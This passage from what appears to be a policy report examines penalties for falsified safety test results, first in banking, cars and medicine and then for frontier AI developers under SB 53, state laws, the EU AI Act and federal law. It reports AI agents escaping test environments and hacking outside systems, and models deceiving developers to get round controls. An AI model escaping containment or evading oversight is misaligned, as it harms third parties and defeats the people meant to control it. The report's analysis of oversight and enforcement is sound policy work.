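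The chance of detection mattered even more. When participants had a nine in ten chance of being caught, 18% chose the cartel under exclusion, compared with 40% under a fine alone. When the chance was one in ten, which is closer to what someone falsifying results in a company laboratory might expect, the figures were 73% and 86%. A lifetime ban is a heavier sanction than missing one round of a game, but the results suggest that regulators who want to deter falsification should first detect more of it.

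### The case against relying on prosecutions

Since the 2008 financial crisis, politicians, journalists and some judges have argued that the United States would have less corporate crime if prosecutors sent more executives to prison. They usually blame the small number of executives imprisoned on a lack of money or will. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, tested this view against more than 100 criminal and civil cases and concluded that convictions are much harder to get than the critics believe.

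Most of the cases came from three banking scandals, over mortgage securities, the Libor interest-rate benchmark and currency trading. American and British prosecutors brought criminal charges against 58 people. The convictions of 19 (33%) survived appeal, and 13 of those 19 (22% of the people charged) went to prison. In American federal courts as a whole, juries acquit fewer than 1% of defendants.

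The number has since fallen further. Tom Hayes, a trader at UBS, wrote openly in recorded messages about moving the bank's figures. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal, and served less than six. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had wrongly taken a question of fact away from the jury.

Libor is unusually relevant to self-certification because banks reported the rate at which they could borrow, and nobody else measured it. Traders asked the employees who submitted the figures to move them up or down. But the definition of the rate was vague enough that defendants could argue a range of answers was honest. The same problem could affect prosecutions over any test that lets the tester choose between several defensible methods.

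The currency cases show how a jury can acquit despite very damaging evidence. Traders at competing banks shared their positions in a chat group that some of them called "the cartel". One testified for the prosecution about how they had coordinated. Under cross-examination, he said that he had never been trained in American competition law and had not thought at the time that he was doing anything wrong. The jury acquitted all three defendants in less than a day.

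Buell found similar problems outside finance. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, prosecutors charged four BP employees. David Rainey, BP's head of exploration for the Gulf of Mexico, was accused of misleading the government about how fast oil was escaping, which is very close to misreporting a test result. A jury acquitted him. Another man was acquitted of a pollution offence, and the other two pleaded guilty to misdemeanours.

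Buell traces these failures to the way large companies work. The evidence of intent is usually strongest against junior and middle-ranking employees, so prosecutors charge them first. Jurors sympathise with the argument that the defendant was doing a job, or is a scapegoat for the company. Without convictions at that level, prosecutors have few insiders to testify against senior executives. Civil cases also had mixed results, even though regulators needed less proof.

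Buell says prosecutors should have more resources and that convictions have value as public condemnation. But he expects more from better regulation, rewards for whistleblowers and liability that gives companies a reason to uncover crimes. He also cites theories that visibly failing to convict can be worse than not prosecuting at all, because it shows how little offenders have to fear.

### How much do the failed prosecutions prove?

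Buell's figures cover people whom prosecutors charge, but deterrence depends on what happens to everyone who offends, and most offenders are never charged. Suppose 1,000 managers falsify results, and prosecutors charge 20 and convict a third of those charged. An offender's chance of conviction is about 0.7%. If prosecutors charge 60 and still convict a third, the chance rises to 2%. More prosecutions can therefore deter more people even if the conviction rate does not improve.

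Buell would answer that the success rate would fall with more prosecutions, because prosecutors have already taken the strongest cases. That is plausible for the banking scandals, where they had thousands of recorded messages and the banks' cooperation. Deterrence would also require many prosecutions. The manager in the earlier example would need to face an 8% chance of punishment, so at a one-third success rate, prosecutors would have to charge 240 of the 1,000 offenders.

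Antitrust enforcement has a better record of jailing individuals. Fonseca and colleagues report that courts jailed 62% of the individuals found guilty in the Justice Department's antitrust cases between 2000 and 2009, a total of 208 people, for an average of 19 months. This percentage excludes people who were acquitted, so it is not directly comparable with Buell's, but it shows that prosecutors can send many managers to jail when the offence is clear and companies have a strong reason to inform on each other.

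Falsified tests probably fall somewhere between price-fixing and securities trading. An employee who invents a patient or a measurement cannot say that everyone in the market does it or that the rules were unclear, and American courts have convicted many people for doing this in clinical drug trials. Volkswagen's software was similarly hard to excuse, and both managers within reach of American courts pleaded guilty. Buell treats the case as an exception, because executives rarely agree to break the law and leave a record of it. In his introduction, he counts one prison sentence among more than a dozen prosecutions outside finance, although his account of Volkswagen lists two.

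When someone misreports by withholding information, the prospects of conviction look more like those in Buell's cases. The jury that acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot had to decide what he knew and why he had kept quiet. The threat of prison is therefore likely to deter invented data more than misleading omissions, and engineers more than the executives above them.

### Scapegoats and the case for punishing both

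The worry about scapegoats is partly about fairness, because a company under investigation can reduce its own penalty by giving prosecutors evidence against employees, usually junior ones. Scapegoating can also weaken deterrence. If managers see that only their subordinates are punished, the people who could stop the falsification are not deterred. And if juries suspect that a defendant is a scapegoat, they may acquit someone who is guilty.

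Sometimes prosecutors have nobody suitable to charge. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, shutting off the power steering and disabling the airbags. More than 120 people died. Buell describes a company in which different employees knew parts of the problem and nobody put them together. Staff called it "the GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed that something should be done and then nobody did it. Investigators identified only one arguably culpable person, an engineer who had corrected the switch without filing the paperwork. Prosecutors did not charge him, and the company paid $900 million.

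Under purely personal liability, nobody would have been punished for those deaths, or only the engineer. The corporate penalty at least gave General Motors a reason to make its departments talk to each other. The same could happen with a test report if one team knows a result is wrong and another signs the application.

Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser give a psychological argument for punishing both companies and individuals in *Battle for Our Souls* (2023). They argue that an employee's motives depend partly on the workplace, whereas economists usually treat motives as fixed and ask how large a threat must be to outweigh them. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, but an employer can make cheating feel normal or loyal. A company that profits from misconduct and faces no penalty has little reason to prevent this. Corporate liability gives it a reason to encourage its employees'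 scruples, and personal liability makes it clear to employees that the choice is still theirs.

Huo and Sooy's experiment partly fits this argument, since managers thought about different people depending on who would pay the fine. It may also complicate the argument, because personal liability kept the managers' attention on the investor they might harm, but adding a penalty for the coworker drew it away. Companies that want honest reports may therefore do better to talk to their engineers about the people who rely on the results than about what a scandal would do to the firm.

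### Making executives answer for the report

One way to hold senior people accountable is to give them a personal duty before anything goes wrong. The United States did this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. The maximum prison term under section 1001 is five years.

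Requiring officers to certify a report makes it harder for them to deny responsibility for it. Many executives ask their subordinates to sign for their own parts of the accounts, which creates a record of who vouched for what. But prosecutors still have to prove that the officer knew the report was wrong. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the new false-certification offence. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

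It is difficult to measure whether certification has made accounts more honest. The Act applied to all listed companies at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. It also created a regulator for auditors and required companies to test their internal controls. If accounting fraud became rarer afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, goes further because it can punish managers who did not know about a violation. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who arranged not to hear bad news would have no defence, and might be easier to punish than one who asked questions and received false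 answers.

The evidence that the regime works comes mainly from the people it covers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, and a large majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this. Interviews and surveys can show that managers document their decisions more carefully, but those records may protect the manager without making the firm more honest.

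Regulators have punished very few senior managers under the regime. One of them was Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, who had approved a letter from the bank that misled the Financial Conduct Authority about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The authority banned him from senior posts in finance, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and a fine of about £1.1 million. The tribunal found recklessness on the civil standard of proof, without a criminal trial. A similar duty for whoever signs a test report would avoid many of the obstacles that Buell describes, although that person would risk their career rather than prison.

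## What penalties do AI developers face today for false safety reports?

California's SB 53 is the only American AI law in force that specifically punishes false safety reports, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Older American fraud laws can cost a company more and sometimes send people to prison. As of early December 2026, no authority appeared to have penalised a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) for misreporting a safety test.

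Frontier developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. Before a release, a developer might measure how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer networks, and then publish the results. These self-reported results resemble a carmaker's emissions results, except that no American agency has to certify the model before it goes on sale. An agency therefore cannot punish a false report by withdrawing approval, which is often the most expensive penalty for a carmaker or drug company.

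| Law | Covered statement | Who is liable | Maximum | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York attorney general |
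| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Illinois attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
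| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowingly false statements in a matter before a federal body | Companies and individuals | Individuals: five years in prison and $250,000. Companies: $500,000 or twice the gain or loss | Justice Department |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Material misstatements and omissions in the registration statement for a share offering | The company, its directors, the officers who sign, and the underwriters | Investors' losses, up to the offering price | Investors |
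| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Claims likely to mislead consumers | Companies and individuals | Usually no fine for a first violation; about $53,000 for each violation of an order | Federal Trade Commission |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Practices likely to deceive the public | Companies and individuals | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | Mainly the California attorney general |

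### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have most of the duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

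The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Without a ban on false statements, a company could comply by publishing almost anything.

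The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A false score on a programming test or a false figure for how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would usually fall outside the ban.

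The ban covers "misleading" statements, so it avoids the gap that *Thompson* left for statements that are true but misleading. A developer that tests whether its model can help to make a pathogen, and describes only the reassuring runs, could violate SB 53 even if every sentence in its report is true. Leaving out the other runs might also breach the developer's duty to summarise the results of the assessments that its framework requires. A developer could narrow that duty by writing a framework that requires fewer tests.

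SB 53 exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere but careless developer gets no protection, nor does one that knows its plausible-sounding claim is wrong. California therefore does not have to prove that anyone lied, so its case is easier to make than a prosecutor's under section 1001, or even the FDA's in generic-drug cases, where the agency must show at least recklessness.

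Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, and allows only the attorney general to sue for it. The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. The section also provides no penalty for the manager who wrote or approved the statement. It does not explain how to count violations, so a report with ten false statements might carry a maximum penalty of $1 million or $10 million.

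Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' objections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption for good-faith and reasonable statements, and dropped independent audits due to start in 2030. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although outside testers may be among the first to notice a false result.

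Developers may black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The full text should then still be available as evidence if the attorney general later suspects that a summary was misleading.

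### The perjury clause that California dropped

California had considered threatening individuals with perjury charges. SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have made developers decide before training a model whether they could reasonably rule out that it would have a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The April 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers that ruled this out to explain why in a certification to the state, under penalty of perjury. Other developers of the largest models would have had to file an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

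Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. The clause resembled the officer certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for company accounts. But a certification made before training is partly a forecast, and it is hard to prove that someone did not believe a forecast.

The draft also treated honest mistakes more strictly than SB 53 does. It excused a good-faith error only if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, without requiring a correction, although repeating the statement after discovering the error would be unlikely to count as good faith.

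Legislators removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 also left out SB 1047's penalties based on a percentage of computing costs, as ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes. Those penalties would have grown with the size of the model, whereas SB 53's $1 million maximum is the same for every large developer.

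### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) banned developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Orrick, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

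New York's final ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions no requirement that the developer knew the statement was false. The final version cut the maximum penalty by 90%, but if courts don't require proof of knowledge, it also made violations considerably easier to prove.

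Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act has the same penalties as New York's law, a similar ban on false statements and an exception for good faith. Of the three states, only Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

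A safety report on a website reaches readers in all three states. According to DLA Piper (2026), New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and the other two laws set no minimum level of local activity. From January 2027, a single false statement could therefore violate all three laws and cost a developer up to $3 million for a first offence.

### The European Union

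The EU's AI Act sets the highest maximum fine of the AI laws. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million.

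Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request for documents or information. The Commission can therefore fine a company that did not check its answer properly. Leaving out a failed test can make an answer incomplete even if nothing in it is false.

A false report is harder to penalize if the developer only publishes it or sends it to the Commission unasked. The Commission would probably have to treat it as a breach of one of the Act's other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, and a company that invents an evaluation has not carried one out. The Commission could also formally ask the company whether the published figures are correct. If the company repeated the false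 figures in its reply, it would commit the violation that is easier to prove.

### False reports to federal agencies

Section 1001 covers only federal matters, and Congress has not required frontier developers to send their safety results to an agency. A developer that knowingly publishes a false result on its website, and does nothing more with it, has probably not violated section 1001.

Using the same result in dealings with the government could be a crime. The company might include it in a bid for a defence contract, repeat it in reply to a federal subpoena, or send it to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models by agreement with developers. Volunteering the information is not a defence, but the company could argue that a report was immaterial if the agency had no decision to make. That argument would fail for a contract bid, because the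 model's safety could affect who wins.

Section 1001 probably does not reach the reports that developers send to California, because SB 53 involves neither federal funding nor federal regulation.

If a federal law required safety reports, developers who knowingly lied in them could be prosecuted under section 1001, even if the new law set no penalty for lying. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced systems take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give it information on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, and one that knowingly gave the department false results would also risk prosecution under section 1001. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September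 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### Statements to investors

An AI company that sells shares to the public takes on much stricter duties, including filing a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed an amended statement on 10 November 2026 that discusses how its safety policy applies to its own research.

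Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company knew about the falsehood or omission. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed the statement are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and believed what it said. SB 53 has no comparable provision for individual liability.

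The damages depend on how far the share price falls. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and they lost a tenth of their value because a safety claim was false, it could owe investors $2 billion. A person who willfully lies in a registration statement also commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 1001 applies too, because the company files the statement with a federal agency.

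Statements about safety are often opinions, however, and courts treat opinions more leniently. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. A company that says "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if its own testers had just reported the opposite. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vaguer promises, such as a commitment to safety, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

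Section 11 covers only the registration statement and documents that form part of it. A safety report on the company's website falls under the general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof of intent or, in most courts, recklessness. The SEC has already applied the fraud rules to small companies that exaggerated their use of AI, including the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The two paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 to settle the charges, which did not concern safety tests.

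### Statements to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. Unlike section 1001, the ban covers statements on a website.

The FTC has used this power against a false test result for an AI product. In 2025 it accused the software company Workado of advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making unsupported accuracy claims and notify its customers, but it paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive claim unless the claim also breaks a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also blocked the FTC's easiest way to recover customers'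 money. A company that later violates an FTC order can owe about $53,000 per violation.

State consumer laws are often more dangerous for a large company because they allow penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each deceptive communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one. At the maximum rate, 400 violations would reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. A misleading safety claim about a product with millions of users could exceed 400 violations if the court counted each reader separately.

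### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

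A much larger case followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this because the reporting duty mainly covers incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The duty also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

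California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that its AI agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

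The gap between 27 and 80 resembles what happens when a laboratory reports only some of its test runs. Whether it was deceptive depends partly on whether OpenAI let readers believe that 27 was the full count. California also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and heavily redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls, and said it was adding isolation and monitoring.

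Other states have sued OpenAI over safety claims about ChatGPT. Florida filed the first case on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its deceptive-practices law and naming the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that the product was safe. Eight more attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These cases mainly concern harm to users, including children. They would test whether general assurances of safety can be deceptive, but are less relevant to false figures in a technical report.

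The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI but has not publicly accused either company of a violation. It subpoenaed both over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

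Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Even if the lawyers are right, the companies would still have to be careful how they answer the Commission's questions.

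### An understated risk report

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said in a review that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated how much its models' progress had accelerated. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

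The speed matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in its amended registration statement that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

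SB 53 might cover the August statement, but a penalty looks unlikely. The speed of research is not itself a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California would have to show that the statement misled readers about such a risk or its management, or that it concerned the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53 and not just a voluntary policy. The state would then have to overcome the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Researchers can honestly disagree about how much AI speeds up their work, and a company that meant to hide the answer would have had little reason to let METR look into it. The good-faith defence would be considerably weaker if internal estimates from August were much higher than the published account.

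The EU's rule is the most likely to cover this kind of understatement, because negligence is enough and an incomplete answer can be a violation. It would apply most clearly if Anthropic had given the Commission the same account in response to a formal request. Section 1001 would apply only if the account had gone to the federal government and there was proof that someone knew it was wrong. The FTC would have to argue that customers choose a chatbot based partly on the speed of its developer's research.

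Faster research would normally make an AI company look more valuable, so an investor who bought shares relying on a report that understated the speed of research may have paid too little. The investor could claim a loss only if the truth lowered the share price, for example by making strict regulation more likely.

Outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. California's attorney general could subpoena it, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

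## What penalties would make AI developers' own test results believable?

To make lying unprofitable for a large AI developer, a fine would have to be thousands of times larger than SB 53's $1 million cap, unless the chance of punishment rose sharply. For example, if a lie is worth $500 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, the fine would have to be at least $5 billion. Raising the chance of punishment is probably more practical than imposing such large fines. That would require developers to keep records they don't have to keep today, and someone with the power to repeat their tests.

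### The value of a month's head start

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion has a new model that will bring in another $1 billion a month, half of it profit. The model fails a test of whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and fixing the problem would take a month. The developer can gain about $500 million by reporting that the model passed and releasing it now. This figure is an assumption, and the gain would be smaller if customers were willing to wait and larger if the first customers tended to stay.

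Lying stops being profitable once the expected penalty reaches this gain. The table gives the expected penalty under the $1 million cap and under the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for this developer. For each expected penalty, it also shows the longest head start that would not make lying profitable.

| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty, $1 million cap | Head start deterred | Expected penalty, 3% of turnover | Head start deterred |
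|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | Under a minute | $15 million | 22 hours |
| 10% | $100,000 | 9 minutes | $150 million | 9 days |
| 33% | $333,000 | 29 minutes | $500 million | 30 days |
| 50% | $500,000 | 43 minutes | $750 million | 45 days |
| 100% | $1 million | 86 minutes | $1.5 billion | 90 days |

The EU's fine deters the developer from misreporting to gain a month's head start only if the chance of punishment is at least one in three. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it even if punishment were certain, because the developer takes in that much about every ten minutes. The maximum applies to each violation, and one dishonest report could involve several, because the penalty clause, as Public.Law reprints it, also covers a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But if the chance of punishment is one in ten, California would have to prove 5,000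 violations and obtain the maximum fine for each to deter the developer.

If exposure also cost the developer $2.5 billion in lost business, its total loss under the EU's rule would be $4 billion, and a one-in-eight chance of exposure would be enough. Whether customers would leave is uncertain. Volkswagen's buyers owned the rigged cars, whereas a company that uses a chatbot to write code may not care much about a false result on biological weapons.

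The chance of punishment under SB 53 is unknown but probably low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and count each day that a violation continues as a new one. A false report that stood for a year could therefore cost a developer $365 million. If the chance of punishment were one in ten, the report would have to stand for almost 14 years before the expected penalty outweighed a $500 million gain. The daily count gives a developer that lied a reason to correct the report sooner. But the bill bans "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression,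 and a defence lawyer could argue that a developer makes a statement on only one day.

The bill would also displace state laws such as SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Prosecutors could seek a higher maximum penalty but would have to prove that a developer acted knowingly, which California does not require. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

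### Why an AI test is harder to prove false than an exhaust reading

An emissions test uses a fixed pattern of speeds, a standard instrument and a standard unit, so if one laboratory reports 64 milligrams per mile and another measures 84 on the same van, an investigator knows that something is wrong. AI evaluations have few such standards. When a developer tests whether a model can break into a computer network, the result depends on how the testers word the instructions, which tools they give the model, and how much time and computing power they allow.

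The number of attempts alone can transform the result. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking in each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65%, but the higher figure is a better guide to the danger because a real attacker would try more than once.

A weak test can also support a reassuring statement. "We found no evidence that the model can help a novice make a pathogen" can be true even if the testers spent only one afternoon looking. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so California could still sue. The developer would answer that its test was reasonable, and a court would have little basis for judging that claim without an agreed standard for how hard testers should try.

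Repeating the test may not settle the matter either. A model's answers vary from run to run, so if a developer reports 12 successes in 50 attempts and an outsider gets 17, chance could easily explain the gap. The developer may also have changed the model since its own test. Outsiders can usually test only the released version, which has safeguards, while developers often run their most sensitive tests without them. By contrast, the researchers who exposed Volkswagen needed only some cars and portable measuring equipment.

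Public reports do little to fill these gaps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a developer withheld or softened bad findings. They define four levels of audit and consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

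### What a developer would have to record

A protocol fixed in advance, complete logs, and a list of every run would make it much easier to prove that a claim about an AI test is false.

Suppose a developer plans to give its model 40 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Before starting, it files a protocol with a regulator or another outsider. The protocol states the exact model version, the instructions, the tools, the time limit, the scoring rule and the score that would count as dangerous. If the developer later raises the danger threshold from 10 tasks to 15 because the model solved 12, anyone who compares the report with the protocol can see the change.

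The logs record every instruction, answer, action and score, with the time of each. An investigator can rescore the runs to find altered results, much as an FDA inspector compares a drug trial report with the patients' records.

Reporting every run exposes selective reporting. If the logs contain 260 runs and the report describes 200, the developer has to explain the other 60. Some will have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed server. A dishonest developer could run tests outside the logging system, but those tests would still use computing power. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors information on how a company allocates its computing power, which could expose a large hidden test, though probably not a small one.

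These records would not stop a developer from choosing a weak test, but they would limit what it could claim from the results. The developer would have to write "The model solved 6 of 40 tasks, with five attempts at each and no internet access", which a reader could judge and a prosecutor could check, instead of "The model is not capable of serious hacking".

Existing and proposed laws require only part of this. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish, but not the logs behind them. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers, and the organisations that assess them, keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Neither requires a developer to commit to a test protocol before testing.

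### What random re-checks did in Gujarat

The best evidence on what detection adds comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The penalties were severe on paper, since the regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor and close a plant that broke the limits, but there was very little oversight of the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

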